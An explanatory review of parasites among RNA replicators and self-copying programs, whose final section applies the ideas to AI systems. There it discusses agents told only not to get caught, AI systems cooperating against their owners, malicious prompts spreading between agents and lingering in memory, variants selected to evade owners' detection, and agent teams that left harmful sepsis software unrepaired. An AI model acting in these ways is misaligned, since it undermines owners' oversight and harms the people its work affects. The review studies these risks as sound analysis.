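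Even so, a small disturbance might have ended this coexistence. *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* measured how well the enzymes of two hosts copied each RNA and put the results into a model. One host's enzyme copied the parasite well, while the other's hardly copied it at all. The measured values for the two hosts and the parasite were at the edge of the range in which the model population survived.

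### Automating the experiment

With transfers by hand, 1,000 hours of replication had taken about 200 days, so Yoshiyama and colleagues built a droplet flow reactor with two small tanks. The first makes fresh droplets and feeds them into the second, which holds about 10 billion droplets with an average diameter of 0.8 micrometres. A magnetic stirrer makes these droplets fuse and split, and droplets leave the tank at the same rate as new ones enter. Dilution and mixing therefore happen while the RNA replicates, rather than between rounds.

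An earlier version sustained replication for only a few hours, and Yoshiyama and colleagues attribute this short duration to excessive stirring. In the new version, they ran the stirrer for 5 per cent of the time in one experiment and 20 per cent in another. RNA persisted for more than 400 hours in both, with irregular oscillations.

The hosts evolved differently in the two runs. With less stirring, a host from the end of the experiment copied faster than the original when alone but barely multiplied when parasites were present. With more stirring, the final host copied no faster than the original when alone but much faster when parasites were present. More stirring brings hosts into contact with parasites more often, which could have favoured resistance. But Yoshiyama and colleagues ran each condition only once and did not claim that stirring had caused the difference.

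### The extinctions of 2026

Kohtoh Yukawa and colleagues then ran a much longer experiment in a droplet flow reactor, reported in *Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system*. It lasted 5,000 hours, or about 1,600 generations, and began with RNA from the manual experiments that had already diversified and long coexisted with parasites. But in the reactor, the RNA lost much of its diversity, and in the later stages it frequently died out.

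Yukawa and colleagues took individual RNAs from the experiment and tested how well they replicated together. They concluded that diversity fell mainly because more frequent dilution in the reactor gave the RNA less time to react. Tests of RNAs that had evolved during the experiment suggested a separate explanation for the extinctions, which was that highly competitive parasites had appeared and hosts that replicated poorly had become dominant.

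The university's account emphasizes mixing more. In the manual experiments, the RNA had five hours to multiply between transfers, whereas the reactor stirred it gently throughout. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026), this more frequent mixing inhibited host replication, which reduced the amount and diversity of RNA. Genetic drift, meaning chance changes in how common each type is, has a stronger effect in small populations. Slightly harmful mutations may then have spread among the hosts and reduced their numbers further, until the hosts died out.

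Besides the reactor run, the evidence for this second account includes serial-dilution experiments and simulations that Yukawa, Yoshiyama and colleagues (2026) describe in *The influence of environmental conditions on diversity and extinction of early RNA*. In these, frequent agitation mixed hosts and parasites so much that it disrupted the advantage of rare types, on which coexistence depends.

The tests of individual RNAs support short reaction time as the main cause of the lost diversity, and the serial-dilution experiments support frequent mixing as a cause of instability. The two causes are compatible because both leave parasite-free droplets less time to produce hosts undisturbed. In Furubayashi and Ichihashi's equations, a lone host produces 60 hosts in 15 minutes, while a host that starts with one parasite produces about 2. After five minutes, the figures are 1.8 and 1.7, so selection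 among droplets has almost no difference to act on, even though the infected droplet already contains about 16 parasites.

The role of genetic drift is less certain. Chance usually outweighs selection only when a mutation changes reproduction by a fraction smaller than about one divided by the number of replicators. At the lowest host concentration that Yoshiyama and colleagues could reliably measure, their reactor would still have held more than 10,000 hosts. Drift could therefore spread mutations with very small effects, but it would not explain a host that replicated much more poorly unless the host population had at some point been far smaller.

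Selection for resistance could explain this. In the 2016 experiment, the resistant enzyme copied hosts about seven times less efficiently than the original, but hosts with this enzyme spread because it hardly copied parasites. A similar host in the reactor could have become dominant while its resistance worked, then died out when a new parasite overcame it. Frequent dilution would make slow replication more dangerous. This sequence would fit both the competitive parasites and the weak hosts that Yukawa and colleagues found, but they have not shown that it happened.

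Droplets alone did not guarantee evolutionary stability for these replicators. RNA that coexisted with parasites under one schedule of dilution and mixing frequently died out under another. Stopping the comparison after 400 hours would probably have hidden this, because RNA in the earlier reactor runs was still replicating at that point.

### Strong dilution and frequent dilution

Dilution does not always harm cooperators. *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes* describes two RNAs that depend on each other. One encodes the replicase and the other encodes a metabolic enzyme. The experimenters increased the dilution from fivefold to a hundredfold whenever the RNA concentration reached about 100 nM. Both RNAs persisted for 79 rounds. The experimenters looked for parasites in five periods and detected them in only one. In a control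 experiment without the stronger dilution, parasites appeared and replicated excessively.

The reason is the number of molecules per droplet. In droplets the size of those used by Bansho and colleagues, a concentration of 100 nM is about 250 molecules per droplet. A fivefold dilution followed by thorough mixing leaves about 50, so once parasites were common, almost every droplet would soon contain one. A hundredfold dilution leaves about 2.5, which separates many cooperators from parasites. But two cooperators that need each other can't be diluted too far, because they must still end up in the same droplet often enough.

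Strong dilution after a long period of growth can protect cooperators because it reduces the number of molecules that share a droplet. Frequent dilution can harm them because it interrupts growth before the droplets have had time to differ in what they produce. The two schedules can have these opposite effects even if they remove the same amount of RNA per day.

### Compositional memory

Droplets may also mix only partly, which most models of temporary compartments leave out. A droplet then still resembles its earlier self in the next round, and differences between droplets can build up, although stirring erodes them. *compositional memory matters for early molecular systems* calls this resemblance compositional memory and models it with a degree of mixing that can vary continuously.

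Waseda University's *分子の「混ざり方」と「過去の状態」が振る舞いを左右* (2026) reports that weak mixing preserved large differences between droplets but tended to favour parasites. Thorough mixing separated hosts from parasites and helped to sustain the hosts, as did stronger dilution. This is the reverse of what dividing vesicles might suggest, since selection among groups of replicators there relies on vesicles inheriting their composition. The experimenters measured how much the droplets mixed with a fluorescent dye, and their results agreed well with the model.

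Memory has a different effect here, probably because the droplets don't reproduce. A droplet full of hosts has used up its nutrients, and its hosts can multiply again only if they reach fresh droplets. A host that starts a round with parasites stays with them if the droplets hardly mix. Furubayashi and Ichihashi's simulations also produced extinction at very low mixing, but there the hosts spread too slowly to survive washout.

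In a longer experiment, four types of RNA coexisted while their proportions rose and fell in regular cycles. The model reproduced these cycles with intermediate rather than complete mixing. These results concern the ecological stability of four types known from the start, and the effect of mixing on long-term evolution remains to be tested.

The difference between thorough and frequent mixing may explain why these results differ from those of Yukawa and colleagues, who found that frequent mixing harmed hosts. Thorough mixing between rounds gives hosts a chance to start without parasites and then multiply undisturbed. Mixing during growth can bring parasites into a droplet after its hosts have started to make the enzyme. If this explanation is right, a reactor that alternated intense mixing with long undisturbed periods should sustain hosts better than one that stirred gently all the time.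 An experiment could test this by varying the timing of mixing while keeping total dilution and total stirring constant.

### Leakage and enclosure

Leakage has the same effect as mixing during growth, even without stirring. According to *compositional memory matters for early molecular systems*, temporary enclosure preserves useful replicators only if the compartments are tight. Many proposed early compartments might not have met this condition. Coacervates, for example, are droplets without a membrane that can exchange RNA within minutes. If a round of growth lasted five hours, parasites could move between these droplets many times and reach hosts that began alone. The population would then behave more like a bulk solution.

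A lipid membrane holds large molecules more securely. *Darwinian Evolution of Self-Replicating DNA in a Synthetic Protocell* (2024) compared self-copying DNA in liposomes (vesicles with a lipid membrane) with the same DNA in bulk. This DNA encodes the proteins that copy it, so an incomplete copy can become a parasite. In bulk, short products appeared by the second round, the full-length DNA gradually declined, and replication had stopped by the sixth round. In liposomes, the DNA persisted for at least five rounds, and full-length copies accumulated.

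This work extends the comparison between bulk and enclosure from RNA to DNA, and from droplets in oil to vesicles more like cells. It is much weaker evidence of lasting protection than the RNA experiments, because five rounds are too few to distinguish coexistence from delayed extinction. The RNA from the manual experiments had coexisted with parasites for about 1,200 hours before it began to die out in the reactor.

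## Parasites among self-copying programs (from 1990)

Parasites also arise among computer programs that copy themselves. Experimenters can read every instruction in these programs, so they can see exactly how a parasite gets itself copied and how a host resists it. But the programs run on a simulated computer whose designer decides how they get memory and processor time, how far they can reach, and when they die. These rules can favour or hinder parasites before any evolution takes place.

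### Tierra

In 1990 Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, built Tierra, a simulated computer whose programs share one block of memory. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes runs that began with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions in a memory with room for 60,000. This program finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a free block of that size and calls a routine that copies the program there, one instruction at a time. The copy then runs as a separate program.

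A program in Tierra can write only to its own memory, but it can read and run any other program's code. To find the copying routine, it specifies a short marker, and the system searches outwards in both directions for the nearest match.

The marker for the copying routine differs by one bit from the marker for the program's end. If a mutation flips that bit, the program calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions. The offspring has no copying routine, so when it calls one, it searches the surrounding memory. If it finds a complete program there, it uses that program's routine to copy itself. Parasites of this kind usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

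Tierra's parasites did less harm than parasites do among RNA replicases. A Tierra parasite runs the host's code on its own processor time, so it doesn't occupy the host and harms it only by competing for memory. The host also copies itself, so it doesn't depend on relatives. It is therefore not a cooperator in the full sense, because it gives up nothing by helping, and it needs less protection than a replicase does.

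### The search limit

Ray generally limited searches to between 200 and 400 instructions. About 375 copies of his original program filled the memory at first, or one for every 160 instructions. A search of 200 instructions in each direction would then cover the space of 2.5 hosts, and a search of 400 would cover five. If only a tenth as many hosts remained, at random positions, between 61 and 78 per cent of parasites would have no host within reach.

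A parasite can't reproduce unless a host is within reach, and its failed searches for one shorten its life. Once the memory is about 80 per cent full, Tierra deletes programs from the top of a queue. These are mostly the oldest programs, but each error, such as a failed search, moves a program closer to the top. When hosts become scarce, parasites therefore die off and the hosts recover. With mutation switched off, the original program and the 45-instruction parasite coexisted indefinitely in a repeating cycle.

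The search limit is important to this explanation, but Ray's runs do not isolate its effect. In his longest runs, he raised the limit to 10,000 instructions, enough to search a third of the usual memory, but he also changed how Tierra allocated processor time so that short programs no longer had an advantage. He studied the cycles of hosts and parasites in detail only in runs where short programs had that advantage.

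Parasites also helped different hosts coexist. Of 20 self-copying programs of different lengths, only eight remained after 30 million instructions. When Ray repeated the run with one type of parasite added, 15 of the 20 remained after 35 million instructions, along with the parasite.

### Resistant hosts and parasites of parasites

As mutation continued, some 79-instruction hosts became resistant. Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, and it multiplied at first but soon died out. Populations dominated by 79-instruction hosts kept out new parasites for long periods, though 51-instruction parasites occasionally invaded. One of these had seven new instructions in place of a single old one, and it coexisted with a resistant host in a stable cycle. Fourteen other parasites of the same length could not invade, so overcoming the resistance took a fairly specific change.

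Other hosts, which Ray called hyper-parasites, evolved to exploit the parasites. When a parasite runs an ordinary host's copying routine, control returns to the parasite at the end. A hyper-parasite's routine instead jumps to the hyper-parasite's own code, which replaces the parasite's record of its location and length with the hyper-parasite's location and length. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

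Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left populations of close relatives. Shorter programs of 61 instructions then evolved that could copy themselves only next to similar programs. At one point in the cycle, each jumped to a marker at the end of the program before it in memory, and control then passed from there into its own beginning. This allowed a new kind of parasite, only 27 instructions long, to occupy the space between two neighbours and capture control as it passed. Tierra's hosts could exclude particular parasites, but others kept evolving.

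Copying errors were a separate danger. Two populations died out soon after their dominant programs grew from about 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400, while the mutation rate stayed the same. Ray generally set the rate of copying errors at one per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At those rates, 92 to 97 per cent of copies of an 80-instruction program are perfect, compared with 37 to 67 per cent for a 1,000-instruction program. Ray suggested that the programs had "melted", much as an RNA sequence does above its error threshold.

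Ray built in the first program, the search limit, the deletion queue and the protection against overwriting, which he compared to a cell membrane. He did not build in parasites, but some of his rules may have encouraged them. In *Environmental bias forces parasitism in Tierra*, Hickinbotham and Stepney (2015) identified four sources of bias in Tierra's evolution. They removed three of them, and parasitism still appeared.

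### Stringmol

Programs in Stringmol, an artificial chemistry, resemble RNA replicases more closely because they copy other programs instead of themselves. In 2021, Simon Hickinbotham, Susan Stepney and Paulien Hogeweg used Stringmol to study how copying evolves in the presence of parasites. Spirov reviews their results in *Co-evolution of replicators and their parasites* (2023).

Each program is a string of symbols, and a replicator copies another string one symbol at a time. In early experiments without spatial structure, short mutants that had lost their copying code soon drove every string to extinction.

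Hickinbotham and colleagues then placed the strings in space, starting with a replicator they had written by hand. Short parasites appeared almost immediately, and in many populations they still destroyed the replicators before the two could form travelling waves like those in Takeuchi and Hogeweg's simulations. In the populations where waves formed, replicators and parasites coexisted through a long period of evolution.

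The replicators became shorter, which made them quicker to copy. They also evolved a way of slowing down copying that reduced the parasites' speed advantage. A fixed delay would have this effect. If a replicator takes 60 steps to copy and a parasite takes 20, the parasite copies three times as fast, but adding 100 steps to each copy reduces this to 1.33 times as fast. Some replicators also evolved ways to distinguish copies of themselves from parasites.

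Some populations suppressed parasites so well that the parasites became rare. Defences then no longer gave the replicators an advantage, so the replicators lost them and became shorter and simpler until new parasites spread. Spirov reports that new kinds of parasite kept arising from mutant replicators, not from existing parasites. Eliminating every parasite would therefore have protected the replicators only temporarily. Colizzi and Hogeweg's model had ruled out this source of parasites.

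The designers supplied the programming language, the spatial structure and the first replicator. The parasites, the waves and the replicators' defences all evolved.

### Avida and built-in parasites

*Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* (Adami and Brown, 1994) introduced a system inspired by Tierra in which programs occupy a two-dimensional grid, and found that local interactions favoured diversity. Experimenters can set Avida to put a new program either in or next to its parent's cell, or in any cell on the grid (*Origin of life in a digital microcosm*, 2017). Comparing the two settings with parasites present would test whether spatial structure protects hosts.

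Avida's parasites differ from those in Tierra and Stringmol. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* describes them as programs that live inside a host and use some of its processor time. A parasite can infect a host only if both perform at least one of the same tasks, such as a logical operation on two numbers, so hosts can become resistant by performing different tasks. Spirov reports experiments by Zaman and colleagues (2014) in which hosts evolved more complex functions with parasites than without them. Hosts and parasites coexisted through a continuing arms race, without the hosts needing to help one another.

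According to *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*, free-living programs in Avida can't evolve into parasites, so the experimenters have to supply them. In that study, the parasites' offspring also landed on random cells. Even if hosts reproduce locally, such parasites can reach any part of the grid, so distance from an infected host gives no protection.

A different system, Symbulation, does vary spatial structure. It simulates hosts with symbionts, which can range from harmful to helpful and sometimes pass directly from a host to its offspring. *Spatial Structure Can Decrease Symbiotic Cooperation* (2019) found that spatial structure made symbionts less helpful when the chance of this transmission was intermediate. Towards Data Science's *The Thin Line Between Parasites and Mutualists* describes what appears to be the same result and gives the intermediate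 range as 40 to 70 per cent.

The proposed explanation is that groups of related variants eliminated parasites, which left fewer kinds of symbiont. Spatial structure can therefore reduce cooperation even while helping to remove harmful partners, because it also removes variety from which helpful partners might have evolved. This result concerns cooperation between two species, whereas most spatial models of RNA are about whether replicators help others of their own kind.

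### Programs that start copying by chance

Tierra, Stringmol and Avida usually start with a program that can already copy. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random programs. Its main experiments used a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each 64 bytes long. The computer repeatedly joined two programs, ran the result as a single program and split it in half again. Because a program could overwrite both itself and its partner, self-copying could arise without a built-in command for copying whole programs. Self-copiers took over within 16,000 rounds in about 40 per cent of runs.

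Most of these soups were well-mixed, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also placed 32,400 programs on a grid of 240 by 135 cells, where each could interact only with programs up to two cells away in each direction. Self-copiers still arose but spread more slowly. A self-copier typically takes over half of a well-mixed soup of n programs in a time proportional to log n, while on a square grid the time is proportional to √n. If one self-copier's descendants doubled every round, they would fill half of a well-mixed soup of 32,400 in about 14 rounds. On the grid they could advance at most two cells per round, so even from the centre they would need more than 30 rounds.

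Different self-copiers could also coexist on the grid. In a version with another programming language, one self-copier quickly took over the whole grid, but after 20,000 steps several variants were competing there. They coexisted as competitors, since each needed only its partner's space and not its help. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reported no experiment with parasites. Every program in their system had the same fixed length, so a mutant could not reproduce faster by becoming shorter, which was one advantage parasites had in Tierra and Stringmol.

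Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected self-copiers mainly by seeing them take over the soup. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a test for individual self-copiers, which makes it possible to distinguish their first appearance from their spread. The first appeared after about 2.5 million interactions on average. Choosing programs at random from a suitable mixture of bytes found self-copiers about ten times as fast, so interaction was not especially good at producing them.

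Knierim and colleagues then cancelled interactions that combined copied pieces of code whenever the combination exceeded a set limit on complexity. Self-copiers still appeared but no longer took over, so restricting interactions can contain a new kind of replicator without preventing it from arising. The restriction would not have favoured cooperators over parasites, however, because it applied to all copying.

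### Useful programs and partial mixing

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) also gave random programs a task. They divided 524,288 programs of 32 bytes among 32 grids and assigned each grid a different polynomial to calculate. A program that gave correct answers was more likely to interact with another, but it could spread only if it also contained code to copy itself.

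The first successful self-copiers filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions. As they spread, they displaced programs that could solve the tasks, so fewer tasks were solved. These self-copiers did their own copying, so they were not parasites, but they removed useful functions much as the short RNAs did in Spiegelman's test tubes. Dropping the task left them more room for copying code, whereas in Tierra, losing code made a program quicker to copy.

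The loss was temporary. Later self-copiers used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, and needed as few as four bytes of copying code. They left room for task-solving code, withstood mutations better and eventually took over. This happened even without tasks, but tasks sped it up.

Cicala and colleagues also varied how often a program's partner came from anywhere in the population instead of from a neighbouring cell. Without this mixing, the programs solved only the simplest polynomials, the linear ones. With 5 per cent mixing, solutions to easy tasks reached other grids and became starting points for solving harder tasks. With 50 per cent mixing, the programs solved fewer tasks than with 5 per cent.

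In this system, however, a program that solved its task became more likely to reproduce but gave its neighbours no benefit that a parasite could exploit. The best mixing rate for finding solutions could therefore be too high to protect cooperators from parasites.

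## Would locality and grouping protect cooperative AI systems? (2023–2026)

AI models are programs too, and people copy the ones that serve them best. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection can therefore act on them. Selection needs only variation among systems, some resemblance between each version and the next, and differences in how fast the variants spread. A company can pass traits on without exact copying, by reusing a successful training method or imitating a rival's product.

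AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing software or running an advertising campaign. If one company tells its agents never to break the law and another tells its agents only not to get caught, the second company's agents can do everything the first's can and a few profitable things besides. Hendrycks argues that they will usually earn more and that other companies will switch to them. He calls such agents selfish, meaning only that their behaviour spreads their own traits at others' expense. In the terms used for RNA, obeying the law is a costly form of cooperation, and an agent that breaks it while others obey is a free rider.

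Hendrycks doubts that kin selection or group selection would lead AI systems to cooperate with people. Kin selection favours helping if the relatedness between helper and recipient is greater than the cost of the help divided by its benefit. (Hendrycks prints this condition the wrong way round, but the argument doesn't depend on it.) AI systems share far more with one another than with people, so kin selection would lead them to favour one another. Group selection would reward loyalty within a group and aggression towards other groups. A group of AI systems would gain from including people only while people made it more effective.

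The RNA results apply only partly to AI systems, because molecular cooperators help other molecules in the same population, whereas people mainly want AI systems to cooperate with humans. A structure that kept AI systems cooperative with one another might help them act together against their owners. The closest molecular parallel is probably the droplet-sorting experiment, in which the ribozyme did not help copy itself and survived because the experimenters kept the droplets in which it worked.

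### What would play each part

| Part | Among RNA molecules | Among AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Copied unit | An RNA sequence | A model's weights, an agent's set-up, or a prompt |
| Shared resource | Replicase and building blocks | Computing time, money, data, users' trust |
| Compartment | A droplet or vesicle | A separate network, a set of permissions, or one owner's systems |
| Mixing | Diffusion, stirring, pooling | Messages, shared memory, and files or agents that move between groups |
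| Death of a group | A vesicle shrinks away, or washout removes a droplet | An owner shuts a group down or restores it from a clean copy |

The weights are the numbers that a model learned in training. For the largest models, they fill huge files that only well-equipped computers can run. An agent's set-up adds instructions, memory and tools to the weights, and anyone with access to the model can quickly start another copy of the agent. A prompt is the text that a model receives, and it can spread too. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes a 2024 finding by Lee and Tiwari that an agent compromised by a malicious prompt can pass copies of the prompt to the agents connected to it. Such a prompt resembles the short RNAs that parasitise Qβ replicase, because it has no copying machinery of its own and relies on whatever model reads it.

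A boundary can stop one of these units and let another through. A network that never allows weights to leave may still deliver messages, and a prompt can spread through messages alone. So an owner has to check separately whether a group is a compartment for weights, for agents and for text.

Copying errors matter much less for AI systems than for RNA. Computers copy weights essentially perfectly, so no error threshold limits a model's size. New variants come from retraining, edited instructions and the memories that agents accumulate. Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary point out that evolving AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. New parasites could then appear much sooner than they would by chance, though defenders can design their responses too.

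Eörs Szathmáry, who helped devise the stochastic corrector model, wrote *Evolvable AI* with Müller and Steels. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The difference is much like that between sorted droplets and a population left to itself.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich had already answered Hendrycks at length in *The Selfish Machine?*, and Boudry continued the argument with Müller and colleagues in 2026. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that today's AI systems are domesticated, like dogs, and always have been. Unlike a gene, whose future depends on what it does, a deployed model does not spread more or less according to whether it deceives anyone, so any deception it shows serves no interest of its own.

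Boudry's argument may hold for a single conversation, but it is less convincing across versions of a product. Hendrycks notes that a system that only appears useful is also more likely to find buyers. If developers keep the versions that users rate highly, and flattery or concealment raises the ratings, then deception affects which traits the next version has. This can happen even if the systems have no drives, just as the short RNAs in Spiegelman's test tubes had none. Boudry's argument does establish that this selection happens through human choices, which people can change.

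### Infection and removal among groups

A simple model shows what separation into groups can achieve. It is an illustration and not a forecast, because nobody has measured the rates it uses. Suppose there are N groups of AI systems, and parasites have taken over I of them. Each infected group infects others at the rate m, and owners reset infected groups at the rate e:

dI/dt = mI(1 − I/N) − eI

The factor 1 − I/N is the share of groups that are still healthy.

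Suppose there are 1,000 groups, one of them infected, and each infected group initially infects another every 30 days. Without resets, parasites hold half the groups after about 207 days (ln(999)/m, where m = 1/30 per day). If tighter isolation cuts this initial rate tenfold, to one new group every 300 days, reaching half the groups takes about 2,070 days. Isolation alone delays the parasites but doesn't stop them from eventually reaching every group.

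Now suppose that owners reset each infected group after 15 days on average. An infected group then infects only half a group before its reset, and the parasite dies out after reaching about one further group. If resets take 60 days, each infected group infects two others at first, and the number of infected groups settles at

N(1 − e/m) = 500

This is coexistence, although a single introduced parasite has an even chance of dying out by luck first. Exclusion requires e to be greater than m. Isolation helps by giving owners more time to reset groups. With the tighter isolation, resetting them after 60 days would be enough, since each infected group would infect only a fifth of another group on average.

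Owners replace infected groups in this model, so healthy groups don't have to outgrow them, as they do in Traulsen and Nowak's rule for dividing groups. The ratio m/e corresponds to R₀ in epidemiology, the average number of people one case infects at the start of an outbreak. Ulrich, in *AI and Ethics*, proposes limits on replication rates modelled on R₀. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Estimating m and e would be a reasonable start.

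The model so far has one parasite of fixed strength, so it concerns only ecological stability. If each healthy group also produces a new parasite once every 1,000 days, about 28 of the 1,000 groups are infected at any time, even with resets after 15 days. Parasites can then no longer be excluded, as was also true when ribozymes in droplets kept producing them by mutation.

Selection can also make the parasites harder to find. For two variants with different rates,

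d/dt ln(I₂/I₁) = (m₂ − m₁)(1 − I/N) − (e₂ − e₁)

A variant that spreads no faster but escapes notice for longer therefore displaces the original, even if nobody designed it to evade detection. If owners need 60 days to recognise it instead of 15, its numbers double about every 42 days while it is rare, and it ends up in half the groups. Owners could counter it by resetting groups at random, but resetting each group every 15 days on average would mean interrupting about 67 groups a day, most of them healthy.

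A reset also has to clear every place where a parasite can survive. *LLM agents security duality* reports that attacks that reach an agent's memory have long-lasting harmful effects. According to *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), shared memory and the connections between agents together determine how fast a compromise spreads, and make it much harder to undo than in a single agent. If shared memory immediately reinfected half of the groups that owners reset, a 15-day schedule would work like a 30-day one, which only just matches the rate of spread in the example.

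### How many neighbours cooperation can afford

The infected-groups model assumes that parasites win inside any group they enter. Whether they do can depend on how many others each system interacts with. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied a population on a network in which everyone has k neighbours. A cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour and gives each of them a benefit b, while free riders pay nothing. Selection favours cooperation if

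b/c > k

The benefit of help must be more than four times its cost with four neighbours, and more than 20 times with 20. As in Traulsen and Nowak's rule, "favours" means that one cooperator is more likely to take over the population than one neutral mutant.

To see why the rule holds, suppose an individual dies, and a cooperator and a free rider next to the empty site compete to fill it. The cooperator has given up kc in total. But because offspring settle next to their parents, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the free rider has, which is worth b. The cooperator comes out ahead if b is greater than kc.

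The rule assumes a large population of constant size, with every site occupied, the same number of neighbours for everyone, and help that affects reproduction only slightly. It also depends on how individuals are replaced. The version above uses death–birth updating, in which a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the site, much as molecules compete for an empty square in the surface models. These competitors are two steps apart, so they haven't been helping each other directly. In birth–death updating, a successful individual reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a neighbour, so a cooperator's help strengthens its own competitors. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, found that selection never favours cooperation under birth–death updating, however the cooperators are arranged at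 the start.

AI systems could fit either version. If a department retires an agent and adopts whichever agent does best in the departments it works with, replacement resembles death–birth. If the owner of a successful agent pushes copies into neighbouring departments, replacement is closer to birth–death. If buyers everywhere copy the same best-selling agent, replacement isn't local, and limiting whom the agents talk to won't produce clusters of cooperators.

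Real contacts also differ in strength. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) extended the theory to networks with weighted links, using an "effective degree" that takes the strength of each link into account when measuring how many neighbours an individual has. An agent that exchanges nearly all its messages with two others and a handful with 50 more should count as having only a few neighbours. Owners may therefore not need to cut every link between groups to keep interactions local.

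Locality can also reduce cooperation. Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli showed this in 2004 with the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and either can dig. Say that a clear road is worth 10 to each driver and the digging costs 8 in total. If both dig, each gains 6. If only one digs, the digger gains 2 and the other gains 10, and if neither digs, both get nothing. Digging alone is better than staying stuck, so in a well-mixed population cooperators do well when they are rare. Their share, x, settles where the two types do equally well:

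6x + 2(1 − x) = 10x

This makes one third of the population cooperators. On a grid, Hauert and Doebeli usually found fewer cooperators than in a well-mixed population, and they found none when digging took enough effort.

In the game behind the b/c rule, cooperators on a grid can form compact clusters that shield most of them from free riders. EvoLudo, Hauert's tutorial website, shows that these clusters fail if the cost of helping is too high relative to its benefit. In the snowdrift game, by contrast, compact clusters don't form because a player does best by not digging when a neighbour digs. Cooperators instead grow in thin branches with free riders on both sides.

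Many jobs that AI agents share look more like the snowdrift game than like copying RNA. If several agents work on one program, a serious fault harms them all, any of them could fix it, and fixing it is worthwhile even for an agent that gets no help. Splitting such agents into small neighbourhoods could leave more faults unrepaired. An owner would need to know which game the agents are playing before choosing a structure.

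### What AI agents do in networks and teams

Experiments with agents built on large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) confirm that the shape of a network affects how harmful content spreads. *Topology Matters* (2025) cites earlier studies in which networks that connect every agent to every other, like a well-mixed population, were particularly vulnerable.

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), agents played a naming game, meeting in pairs to try to settle on a shared convention. Some agents never changed their choice. They influenced the population most efficiently when they occupied the hubs, the positions with the most connections.

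The infected-groups model treats all groups alike, so it doesn't account for hubs. Suppose that 990 groups have two links each and ten hubs have 200 each. About half of all link ends are then at the hubs, so a parasite that follows a random link reaches a hub about half the time, although hubs make up only one per cent of the groups. Owners might therefore achieve more by checking the ten hubs frequently than by spreading the same effort over the other 990 groups.

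None of these agents were competing to be copied, and neither were the agents in two larger studies from the autumn of 2026. Those studies are still relevant to whether dividing AI systems into groups makes them safer.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No software could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In each team, one agent acted as manager and divided the programming among the other eight, who couldn't message one another.

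The teams' software usually caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' software. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share caught was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. How a model behaves alone, or in teams on one task, therefore does not reliably predict how its teams will behave on another task.

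These teams had no free riders, since all the agents were copies of one model with a common goal, which in genetic terms is the highest relatedness possible. But the agents took less responsibility for the whole. Agents in teams tested the finished software on real data less often, and when they did notice that it would harm patients, they were less likely to fix it. The sepsis gap averaged 24 points across the models, and it shrank to 4 once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether anyone had tested the software, found harm and tried to repair it. The link was weaker in the news task.

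Neither peer review nor telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one programmer authorized to change any file. Narrow permissions help contain a parasite, but they also discourage cooperative agents from repairing damage outside their own areas. A safety lead who can change any file restores those repairs but is also a hub, so an infected lead would do more damage than any other member. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

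In the second study, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent worked for a different person and shared a resource with the other agents on its team. The study compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all the researchers' jobs. The table gives the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible result, averaged over the scenarios.

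| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator for all users | 64 | 32 |
| One agent per user, able to communicate | 30 | 12 |
| One agent per user, unable to communicate | 7 | 2 |

The worst arrangement stopped the agents from exchanging messages but left them sharing a budget. This isolation gives none of the protection of compartments, because overuse by one agent still harms all the others. A droplet separates its contents from other droplets' building blocks as well as from their parasites. To give the agents the same protection, the budget's owner would have to divide the budget too.

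More communication wasn't always better, though. In a simulated clinic, agents booked urgent patients into a full calendar and could read shared notes. Teams of Opus 5 agents that could not send messages succeeded in 81 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent for teams that could.

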